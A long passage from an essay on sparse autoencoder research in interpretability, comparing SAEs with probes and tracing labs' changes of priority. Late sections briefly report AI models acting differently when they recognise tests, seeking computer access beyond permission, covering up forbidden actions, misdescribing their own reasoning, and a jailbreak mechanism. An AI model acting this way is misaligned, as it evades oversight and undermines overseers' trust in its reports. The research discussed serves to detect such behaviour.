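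Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, an entry in a directory of AI safety research, lists 43 outputs, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Nanda co-wrote 12 of them. The list includes the sprint report, the three papers by Bussmann and colleagues, and SAEBench, but most of the 43 came from other groups, including Anthropic, EleutherAI and several universities. This is some evidence that interest in SAEs didn't depend on one program. But a program's influence may not show in affiliations. Hoagy Cunningham, who co-wrote the Anthropic paper on circuit tracing that appears on the list, had worked on the first SAE paper as a MATS fellow.

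Shallow Review estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time people work on sparse coding, which is 10% to 20% of MATS's 2024 estimate for the whole technical AI safety field. The share is probably lower if the field has grown since. With that many people, SAEs could easily dominate interpretability, but most AI safety research was on other topics.

### Refining SAEs or questioning them?

BatchTopK and the Gemma sprint best fit the view that newcomers refined an established method. In both, people took SAEs as given and improved one step in training or using them. ML Anthology lists four publications by Bart Bussmann, all about SAEs. Refinements like BatchTopK are a sensible way to start a research career, but they don't test SAEs against simpler methods.

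The canonical-units paper does not fit the view that the program taught fellows to accept SAEs uncritically. In their first months in Nanda's stream, Bussmann and Leask were questioning a central hope for SAEs, and they published the stitching report less than a year after the paper by Bricken and colleagues. SAEBench then let others see which improvements mattered. Leask later worked with Nanda on a different way of breaking activations into parts.

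Newcomers both built SAEs and criticized them, often on the same project. With Matryoshka training, for example, finding a fault led directly to a better SAE. Most of this criticism concerned which kind of SAE to use and how to interpret it, but Kantamneni, the MATS fellow Joshua Engels and colleagues asked the more basic question of whether SAEs improved on simpler methods at all.

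## Experiments comparing sparse autoencoders with simpler methods

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are easiest to compare with linear probes on detection, the task of telling from a model's activations whether a text has some known property. A linear probe is trained on the activations themselves, and an SAE probe is trained on the SAE's latents. Two groups ran this comparison in 2025, and the SAE probes did worse in both studies. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both, and both used Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from two unrelated groups.

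### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the larger study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, in Nanda's MATS stream. They collected 113 datasets of texts with yes-or-no labels, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a place is in Manhattan, whether a tweet sounds happy and whether a headline made the front page. They ran most tests on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main ones on a Llama model of similar size.

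The group thought SAEs were most likely to help when training data was scarce or flawed. An activation in a model of this size has thousands of entries. With only 20 labeled examples, many directions will separate the examples perfectly, and most of those directions will fail on new texts. If latents correspond to real concepts, a probe limited to a few of them should be less likely to overfit.

To build an SAE probe, the researchers took the layer 20 activation at a text's last token and ran it through the SAE's encoder. They ranked the latents by the difference between their average value on texts labeled yes and their average on texts labeled no. A latent that averages 3.0 on basketball players and 0.2 on other athletes has a difference of 2.8, so it ranks above one that averages 5.0 and 4.5, a difference of 0.5. They kept the top 16 or 128 latents and fitted a logistic regression on them,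 which is a standard way to find a linear probe's weights.

The five baselines used the original activations. They were logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbors (which labels a text like the most similar training examples), decision trees and small neural networks. The group tried ten settings for each. They scored every probe by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" text above a random "no" text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

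Picking the best test score from many probes exaggerates how good the probes are. Suppose three SAE probes would each average 0.90 over many test sets, but score 0.88, 0.90 and 0.93 on the one used. Reporting only the 0.93 would credit SAEs with an extra 0.03. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the best method on separate validation data and only then looked at its test score. They did this once with the baselines alone and once with SAE probes added. The difference between the two test scores is how much a practitioner would gain from having SAEs available.

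With up to 1,024 good training examples, an SAE probe scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes as an option slightly lowered the average test score. This can happen because validation data is noisy, so a probe may score best there but do worse on new texts. The group then made the task harder in four ways.

| Difficulty | Range tested | Average effect of using SAEs |
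|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training texts | No meaningful gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% of texts labeled yes | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to 50% of training labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted test data | 8 datasets with altered test texts | Often worse |

Validation scores predict test scores poorly when labels are wrong or the data has shifted, so the group compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

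In one of the shifted datasets, the task was to detect the phrase "living room" in French texts. A latent that seemed to represent living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on the French ones. It responded to the English phrase but not at all to the French one. The group also removed latents that looked irrelevant to the task. This raised the score by 0.024 and 0.052 on two datasets, much less than the shift had lowered it, so irrelevant latents were not the main cause of the drop.

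The choice of layer may have favored the baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because the baselines did best there. Another layer might represent some concepts with just a few latents, which would help an SAE probe more than a probe that can already combine thousands of entries. Changing the layer seems unlikely to reverse the result on so many datasets, but the group didn't test every method at every layer.

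### Early gains that disappeared

In October 2024, Trenton Bricken and other Anthropic researchers reported that SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the baseline was too weak. To cover the whole text, the Anthropic group had taken each latent's highest value on any token. This suits latents because they are mostly off, so a single mention of a concept stands out. For the baseline, the group had done the same with the original activations, where each entry mixes many features. If two tokens have the activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), the highest values are (3, 3), which matches neither token.

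Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same method on a random sample of 60 of their datasets. SAE probes that used only the last token had beaten the baselines in 2.2% of cases, and probes that used the highest values from the whole text beat them in 19.6%. The group then built a better baseline that learned which tokens to weight most heavily, and the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. That drop amounts to only six or seven datasets, but it is more than half of the apparent advantage.

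The disagreement about whole-text probes isn't fully settled. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, compares this result with a favorable one by Gallifant and colleagues, who tested SAE classifiers only against last-token baselines. Both groups combined latents from several tokens, so that choice alone can't explain their disagreement. Finding the cause would require using the same model, data, latents and type of classifier in both tests.

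SAEs also seemed useful for finding mistakes in data. In an established dataset of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent responded to many ungrammatical sentences that were labeled grammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and their vote differed from the official label on 25%. On those sentences, the single latent matched the vote much more often than logistic regression did. But the group later found that it could also identify the mislabeled sentences using logistic regression.

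The same thing happened with a dataset for telling AI-written text from human text. A latent with an AUC of 0.82 responded mainly to periods, because the AI texts usually ended in a period while the human texts often ended in a space. When the group ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. SAEs weren't necessary for finding the flaw, but they made it easier to notice because websites already had descriptions of their latents.

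The group also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, including BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant, so better reconstruction had apparently done little to improve detection.

Kantamneni and colleagues didn't see their study as an argument against all SAE research. They acknowledged that even a perfect list of a model's features might give a probe only a small advantage, in which case detection would be a poor test of SAEs. Their main advice was to put as much effort into improving the baseline as into the new method.

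### Detecting harmful requests

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose one task with an obvious practical use, which was detecting when a user is trying to do harm, even if the user has disguised the request. They reasoned that if SAEs would later help with more ambitious goals, they should already make some practical task easier.

The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 examples for an out-of-distribution test. The test requests came from different collections, and the harmful ones were disguised in ways that didn't appear in the training data. The test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting alarming words.

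The team expected linear probes to do well on familiar data but thought SAE probes might generalize better. A linear probe can use every entry of an activation, including entries that correlate with harmful requests only in the training data. A probe limited to a few SAE latents would have to rely on the main concepts, if the SAE had learned them.

The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they did noticeably worse out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

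One possible reason was that the original SAEs had learned from ordinary text rather than the model's replies in conversations. The team continued training them on chat data, which closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked no better.

Another test suggested that the SAEs were losing information. The team trained linear probes on the full reconstruction, which combines all the latents, instead of on just a few latents. Suppose that in the two-entry network from earlier, a harmful request produces the activation (1, 2) and a harmless one produces (1, 0). An SAE that has learned only the direction (1, 0) will reconstruct both as (1, 0), so no probe on the reconstructions can tell them apart. If a probe works on the original activations but does worse on the reconstructions, the SAE has probably discarded something useful.

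The table shows how much lower the AUC was with reconstructions than with the original activations.

| SAE | Training data | Familiar test data | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After more training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A loss of 0.048 means the probe ranks a harmless request above a harmful one in about five more of every 100 pairs. The loss on familiar data was tiny, perhaps because the reconstructions still contained other clues that worked there but not on the new requests. The result doesn't prove that the reconstructions lost the information entirely, because some of it could remain in a form that a linear probe can't use, or the probe could have settled on a worse direction.

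Smith and colleagues suggested several explanations for the poor SAE results. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or the SAE's dictionary may lack some of the concepts it needs. The SAE may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as the real signal, so using only a few latents would not protect against them. The team was no longer sure that even an ideal SAE would have beaten the linear probe.

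SAE probes also couldn't have done much better on this task, because the linear probe was already almost perfect. The team would have considered it a good sign if SAE probes had performed nearly as well while working differently. The experiment showed that linear probes were good enough for this task and that these SAEs lost something relevant to it, but it couldn't show whether SAEs would help with a property that linear probes detect badly. The team treated the result as one of several reasons to put less effort into SAE research.

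### Steering a model with latents

Steering means changing a model's activations to change what it writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making Gemma 2 models bring up a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while still answering the user's question. It used 500 concepts taken from automatic descriptions of SAE latents.

Another language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and an answer with a 0 on any of them gets 0. A method therefore can't earn a high score by making the model repeat "bridge" endlessly.

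The same concepts also served as a detection test. These are the average results over two models and two layers in each:

| Method | Steering score | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 (asking a language model) |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | Not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labeled data | 0.157 | 0.917 |
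| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The difference in means resembles the earlier "Love" minus "Hate" method, but uses averages over many texts with and without the concept. It beat SAEs at both detection and steering. Linear probes were excellent at detection but even worse than SAEs at steering, so no simple method was best at both tasks.

Much of the SAE's trouble with detection came from choosing the wrong latent. Wu and colleagues first chose latents by their automatic descriptions, some of which were inaccurate or too narrow. When they used labeled examples instead, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, only slightly above the 0.914 from counting the words in each text. Choosing latents this way didn't improve steering.

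In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that researchers should choose latents by their effect on the model's output. A latent may respond strongly to a word without making the model write about it. One latent in their study responded to "primary", but turning it up made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if continuing the phrase "primary school". By contrast, another latent made the model write a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair.

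Arad and colleagues measured how much each latent raised the probability of its associated words after a neutral opening, and dropped those with little effect. On Gemma 2 9B, this filter raised their SAEs' average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. They report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare the filtered scores with the lower ones Wu and colleagues reported, 0.191 and 0.140. The filtered scores appear to cover only concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the scores for other methods cover all 500.

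Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offered what they called a partial rebuttal. They matched latents to topics using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. With these labels, steering with SAEs performed almost as well as LoRA but worse than prompting. The method needs thousands of labeled texts, so it loses one of the main attractions of SAEs. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also attributes part of the problem to how researchers pick latents, and reports that simply taking those with the highest statistical scores is not the best way.

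The rebuttals show that the original comparison understated what SAEs could do, but none of them shows SAEs beating a plain instruction in the prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen think that is a hard standard to meet because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Still, anyone who only wants a model to mention a bridge can ask for that in the prompt.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small Gemma models fail questions about hazardous biology without harming their other abilities. Farrell and Lau did the project at MATS, and the paper came out in October 2024, before the other negative results described here.

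The test had 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The older model got 44% right, while random guessing would get about 25%. To find questions whose answers the model knew rather than guessed, the group put the options in all 24 possible orders and kept only the 172 questions the model answered correctly every time. A model that always chose the first option would be right in only 6 of the 24 orders.

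The group looked for latents that were often active on texts about hazardous biology and rarely on ordinary text. Switching these latents off had no noticeable effect, so the group had to set them to large negative values whenever they became active. In one example, the model normally gave the right answer with more than 99% confidence. When the group set a latent for evolution and natural selection to about −20, the model was just as confident in a wrong answer.

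On the newer model, changing 10 latents gave a better balance between removing biology knowledge and preserving ordinary text prediction than changing 20 or 50. The SAE method and the baseline, a fine-tuning method called RMU, could remove similar amounts of knowledge. The SAE method did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but less to the prediction of ordinary web text. It also left the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who could run the model without the intervention could still get the knowledge from it.

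It is also uncertain how much the effect depended on the meaning of the latents. The group repeated the experiment with random directions in place of the biology-related ones. The random directions worked much worse in the newer model, as expected if the latents' meaning mattered. But they worked about as well in the older model, so the method may simply have disrupted that model whenever biology came up.

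Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the way of intervening on them would have to change substantially to compete with fine-tuning. A follow-up has a more optimistic title, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025).

### SAEs trained on random models

Many SAE researchers had relied on latents being easy to interpret. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether easily interpreted latents showed that an SAE had found something the model had learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, so the copies contained nothing learned from text.

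They scored the latents with the help of a language model, much as Cunningham and colleagues had. In many cases, latents from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones. The gap was clear in the smallest models but mostly vanished in the largest. This may be why Bricken and colleagues found a difference when they made the same check on a single-layer model in 2023.

A random model can produce interpretable latents because its input still has structure. The word "dog" enters the network as the same list of numbers every time, and random layers can preserve that pattern. An SAE can then learn a latent for "dog" that is easy to describe but doesn't reflect anything the model learned in training. When Heap and colleagues replaced every token with fresh random noise, so that "dog" entered as different numbers each time, the scores fell to about the level of chance.

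The latents from trained and random models did differ in one way. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which fits the idea that they represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, most latents responded to only one or a few words at every layer. SAEs may therefore find something real in trained models, but a high average interpretability score is not enough to show that they do.

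In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but made parts of the SAE random. In one version, the latents' directions had to stay close to their random starting points, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting concepts with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted changes to the model's factual answers.

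The directions in this version weren't entirely random, since at a cosine similarity of 0.8, up to 36% of a direction's squared length can come from training. When the group kept the directions completely fixed, the SAE explained 58% of the variation in activations, compared with 85% for the normal version, and did worse at changing factual answers. But some of the scores stayed high. With more than 70,000 latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

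The group also built artificial data from 3,200 known features to check which features an SAE missed. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation but found only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones. The fourth design, TopK, found 43%. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

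### SAEs trained with different random seeds

An SAE's weights start at random values determined by a number called the seed. In their 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that changing the seed changed the features an SAE learned from the same data. For example, one SAE might have one latent for female names and another for "Lily", while a second SAE divides the same names by language.

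This counts against the hope that an SAE reveals a network's single correct set of parts, as does the work on canonical units by MATS fellows. The latents can still be real, just as two people who each list 100 animals will produce different lists even if every animal on them is real. Jørgensen and Hansen similarly conclude that nobody should treat an SAE's latents as a complete list.

The practical risk is greatest when a researcher finds no latent for a concept such as deception, because another training run might have produced one. Good scores on other tests don't remove this risk, because SAEs can perform alike without containing the same latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle.

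### Where SAEs have been useful

SAEs helped Smith and colleagues clean their data. Among the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests, they noticed one for question marks. Only the harmless training examples included questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final test. That improved the linear probe too, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. They thought they might never have noticed the problem if they had used only linear probes, though Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws that way.

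SAEs had also succeeded earlier on some practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a study in which SAEs did better than baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labeled data was scarce. In others, SAEs helped find and remove bias in a classifier and identify undesirable features in a model trained to predict human preferences. Each study looked closely at one example, and the quality of the baselines varied. Smith and colleagues also saw promise in using SAEs to audit models and investigate unexplained failures.

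Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs tend to do worse than simpler methods at detection, steering and unlearning, where the researcher names a concept at the start. SAEs do better when the researcher doesn't know which concept matters and needs a list of candidates. They argue that most of the conflicting results fit this pattern.

Their main example is a method they had developed for generating hypotheses, for instance about what makes people click on headlines. In that case, the method trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picks the latents that best predict clicks, and has a language model describe them. One hypothesis might be that headlines about protests get more clicks. The method produced more hypotheses that held up statistically than several methods that didn't use SAEs, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

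An unreliable latent does less harm when it is used to suggest hypotheses than when it is used to block harmful requests. A researcher with a hypothesis about protests can check it by labeling the headlines directly, without the SAE, so the check can succeed even if the latent missed a quarter of the protest headlines. If a latent used as a filter misses a quarter of harmful requests, the filter will let that quarter through.

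Peng and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on explaining individual answers, which uses close relatives of SAEs. In one case, a model had written a line of verse ending in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line, which ended in "rabbit". Further experiments confirmed that the model had prepared the rhyme in advance. Other researchers have used SAEs to study the human judgments that developers use to train chatbots, and found that raters had often preferred toxic responses.

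The distinction between known and unknown concepts is useful, but Peng and colleagues drew it after most of the results were available, so it still needs testing on new cases. The dataset flaws don't fit it neatly, because nobody knew about the periods or the mislabeled sentences beforehand, yet an ordinary probe could also find them. An SAE may have a clearer advantage when a dataset has several flaws, because it can list them separately while a probe gives only one direction.

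Fair comparisons are also harder for discovery than for detection. A detection test has right answers, so anyone can propose a stronger baseline and measure the difference. For discovery, researchers have to decide what counts as a good find, and the result may depend on how long they spend looking with each method. Kantamneni and colleagues found SAEs more convenient because other people had already built websites for browsing latents. This helps users, but similar tools for probes might remove that advantage.

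### From a weak method to a bad decision

These experiments tested particular SAEs on particular tasks. Most used Gemma Scope, so some of the failures could be specific to that set of SAEs. The case against SAEs as a general replacement for simpler methods is still fairly strong, because several groups looked for an advantage on different tasks and seldom found one.

Researchers may still have been right to work on SAEs. Suppose that in early 2024 SAEs had a one-in-five chance of becoming ten times as valuable as probes, and would otherwise be worthless. An SAE project would then have been worth twice as much as a probe project on average, even though it would probably fail. Smith and colleagues similarly argued that the field's large investment in SAEs made most sense while they still seemed likely to transform interpretability.

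The experiments also can't show whether too many or too few people worked on SAEs. In Kitcher's model, the right number depends on things such as the size of the community, which a detection score can't measure.

A better criticism is that the comparisons came so late. In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two studies in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task, and not many more in which they had helped. Yet researchers could have run a small version of the test with the SAEs of late 2023, since logistic regression is an old method. Some people at MATS eventually ran such tests, including Farrell and Lau in 2024 and Kantamneni and Engels a few months later.

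## Why labs cut back or kept their sparse autoencoder work

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made sparse autoencoders (SAEs) its main subject in early 2024 and set most of that work aside about a year later. Anthropic, whose October 2023 paper had helped make SAEs popular, kept using them and closely related methods. Both teams knew the method well, and DeepMind's had put so much work into it that it had nothing to gain from calling it a disappointment, so their judgments deserve some weight. But labs also choose research to suit their staff, models and deadlines.

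### DeepMind's change of course

In April 2024 Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to train SAEs on larger models and to do more basic research on how SAEs work. Many of the results it shared were about training details. For example, the team found that ghost grads, an extra loss term Anthropic had proposed to reduce the number of dead latents, worked less well than resetting those latents. It then modified ghost grads until they were competitive.

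The team also studied steering vectors such as "Love" minus "Hate". New vectors it built from SAE latents sometimes steered the model better than the originals, but in other cases the team struggled to get an improvement. DeepMind got these mixed results against a simpler method almost a year before it cut back its SAE work.

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team was putting fundamental SAE research aside for now. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward for interpretability, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods.

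Their own failure to beat linear probes at detecting harmful requests would not have changed their plans by itself. But Kantamneni and colleagues had also found negative results on other detection tasks, Farrell and colleagues on unlearning, and Wu and colleagues on steering. The few cases where SAEs clearly beat baselines mostly involved narrow or contrived tasks, such as recognizing regular expressions, which are probably easy for an SAE to capture.

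Several failures to beat a baseline are much stronger evidence against SAEs than one. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that SAEs are a big step forward, and expects them to beat the baseline on 60% of suitable tasks if they are and on 20% if they aren't. One failure lowers the researcher's estimate to 33%, and four independent failures lower it to 6%. The real drop should be smaller, because most of these tests used the same set of SAEs and could share its faults.

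Smith and colleagues also doubted that SAEs would ever give a complete list of a model's concepts, or that such a list exists. They noted that a latent's weak activations often didn't fit its description, and cited Sharkey and colleagues for further flaws. They were just as doubtful that related methods, such as transcoders, would transform the field soon.

From this they speculated that the field was somewhat over-invested in SAEs. They did not estimate how many people should work on SAEs, and they did not want everyone to stop. They still saw a use for SAEs in investigating puzzling model failures and finding accidental patterns in datasets. They advised other SAE researchers to stop chasing small gains in reconstruction and instead pick a known fault, work out its cause and test a fix, as researchers had done when they used Matryoshka training to address feature absorption.

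The team turned to comparing versions of a model to see what had changed, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason step by step. It would consider returning to SAEs if someone made real progress on their main problems. The team admitted that it's hard to tell in advance which faults can be fixed, so its decision was a bet on where its time would do the most good.

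### Nanda's later statements

Nanda, who runs the DeepMind team, had already raised doubts about SAEs in his December 2024 talk. By July 2025 he was calling them overrated in an interview with Robert Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization.

Nanda gave Wiblin several reasons. Probes were better at finding a concept that researchers could already name, and 80,000 Hours, which published the interview, quotes him as "a big convert to probes". SAEs also had a problem called feature absorption, though he thought it was solvable with effort. The SAEs for Gemma 2 took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing power as training GPT-3.

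He still saw successes, such as an Anthropic contest to discover a model's hidden goal, which the teams with SAEs won. He had once hoped for a small chance of an enormous benefit from interpretability as a whole, but now hoped for a good chance of a moderate one. He no longer expected anyone to understand a model well enough to guarantee that it wasn't deceptive, and he doubted that other safety research could guarantee this either.

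Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this view into a research strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025. They had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. They now chose problems that mattered for safety and measured progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for goals nobody can test yet. For each task, they advised researchers to try simple methods such as prompting and probes before more elaborate ones. They also called on more interpretability researchers, in companies and universities, to work this way.

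Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had made "significant tactical errors" in their 2024 SAE research. They had relied on the usual reconstruction measure. A perfect score would have been very valuable, but nobody expected one, and they couldn't say what a somewhat lower error would make possible. They felt they had learned little in the first six months after Bricken and colleagues' paper about whether SAEs could make any activation readable. They then learned much more from proxy tasks. Because they had changed their minds, they may have seen their old mistakes as more obvious than they had been at the time.

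Their main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of bad behavior unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better at this than the simple vector, despite the effort spent on finding cleaner directions. Nanda opened with the same case the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

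One commenter on the post objected that judging research by its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used and would have struggled to justify their work by results within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. Nanda and colleagues thought that part of the field should keep doing research driven by curiosity, but that too many people already preferred it.

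The team aims to learn within two weeks whether a direction is working, and recommends extending an exploratory project at most once if it hasn't led to a proxy task. Lakatos, by contrast, was prepared to give a young research program decades. The team's limit applies to single projects, and a method can survive many failed projects, but if most people in the field followed this advice, a slow method would have few supporters.

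### How Anthropic used relatives of SAEs

Weeks after DeepMind's update, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said recent advances had opened up the "tantalizing possibility" of succeeding at interpretability before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. One of these advances was Anthropic's work on attribution graphs, which it published in March 2025.

An ordinary SAE describes what is in an activation, but not how the network produced it. Researchers trace that by replacing parts of the network with transcoders and following the latents from layer to layer. If they hold the model's attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one latent on a later one is the earlier latent's activation times a weight.

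Suppose a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A latent for Texas has the value 2 and a weight of 0.6 to a later latent for saying "Austin", so it contributes 1.2. A latent for capital cities has the value 1 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 0.5. The graph shows these contributions as arrows, and researchers remove the weak ones to make it readable.

Transcoders make errors, so the graph also needs nodes for whatever they fail to reconstruct. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by changing the latents in that model. If they replace the Texas latents with California ones and the answer becomes "Sacramento", the model probably used the state as an intermediate step.

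The news site Inc. Russia summarized Anthropic's findings about its model Claude. Claude planned rhymes in advance and sometimes used concepts shared between languages. For arithmetic, it made a rough estimate alongside a precise calculation, but when asked how it got the answer, it described a different method. By default it declined to answer questions without enough information, and a signal for familiar subjects switched this off. Researchers could make it invent facts by activating that signal for an unfamiliar subject.

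They also studied a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. Once Claude had begun a harmful sentence, the pressure to finish it grammatically kept Claude from refusing until the sentence ended, even after it had detected the danger. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey followed up by studying a jailbreak that failed.

These findings are consistent with DeepMind's results because they fit the distinction Peng and colleagues drew between known and unknown concepts. Nanda and colleagues agreed that SAEs were good at discovery, and gave implicit planning as an example. The two labs disagreed mainly about how much further research such discoveries justified.

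### Anthropic's later work and new priorities

Anthropic continued to study SAEs after DeepMind cut back. In July 2025, Anthropic's researchers called SAEs a promising way to understand AI models used in biology. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a study of how a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict whether the feature will steer the model's behavior. This is close to the problem Arad and colleagues raised about choosing latents.

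Anthropic also used an SAE in its safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that sometimes tried to gain more access to a computer than it had permission for. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that latents for security risks, unsafe patterns and persistence after failure were active during these attempts. Suppressing the latents for risk, the obvious fix, made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to decide against dangerous actions.

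Meanwhile, other methods were taking over some of the work. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. This is still an autoencoder, but readable text replaces the list of latents. Subhash Kantamneni, one of the paper's lead authors, had previously led the study of SAE probes on 113 datasets.

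In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the new method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. AI agents that used the method beat baselines at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The method's training rewards only good reconstruction, so a fluent description can still be wrong. The group checked its main findings with independent methods.

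In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted substantially over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now favored work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, as well as research on how models think at other levels of description.

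Most of Lindsey's reasons concerned changes in AI. Newer models could solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people could no longer rely as much on reading it. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers needed to find out why. But Lindsey also acknowledged that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while turning activations into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already used such tools in its monitoring, though they weren't reliable enough to be the main defense.

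### How long the correction took

DeepMind's update came 18 months after the first influential SAE paper.

| Date | Event | Months since first paper |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues publish their SAE paper | 0 |
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues publish theirs | 1 |
| April 2024 | Google DeepMind makes SAEs its main goal | 7 |
| October 2024 | Farrell and colleagues find that SAEs don't beat fine-tuning at unlearning | 13 |
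| December 2024 | Nanda gives a talk on the evidence and problems | 15 |
| January 2025 | Sharkey and colleagues publish a review with detailed criticism | 16 |
| February 2025 | Kantamneni and colleagues report that SAE probes rarely help | 17 |
| March 2025 | Smith and colleagues announce DeepMind's change of course | 18 |

DeepMind reacted quickly once unfavorable comparisons appeared. Its update came five months after Farrell and colleagues' paper, and the team ran its own experiment during those months or earlier. Few research groups abandon their main project so soon after the first bad results, and Kuhn would have defended persisting much longer.

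The 13 months before October 2024 are harder to defend. Shallow Review estimated that 50 to 100 people worked full-time on sparse coding. At that level, the field would have spent roughly 54 to 108 person-years on SAEs before the first of these negative results, and another 21 to 42 before DeepMind's update. The true figures are probably lower, since fewer people worked on SAEs at the start.

Some of that work was necessary for the later tests. Kantamneni's and Smith's groups both relied on the SAEs that DeepMind had trained for Gemma 2, and if the small SAEs of 2023 had failed, people could have blamed their size. Still, DeepMind could have learned what to measure from an early comparison with probes, before it spent so much on training. The field changed its mind quickly, in eighteen months, but for much of that time nobody asked the question that eventually changed DeepMind's mind.

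### What a change of priorities can prove

A lab may leave a method because other work has become more valuable, even if the method is as good as before. Suppose that between 2024 and 2026, models begin to misbehave in ways that someone must investigate. If that work becomes more valuable than an SAE project, a sensible lab will switch.

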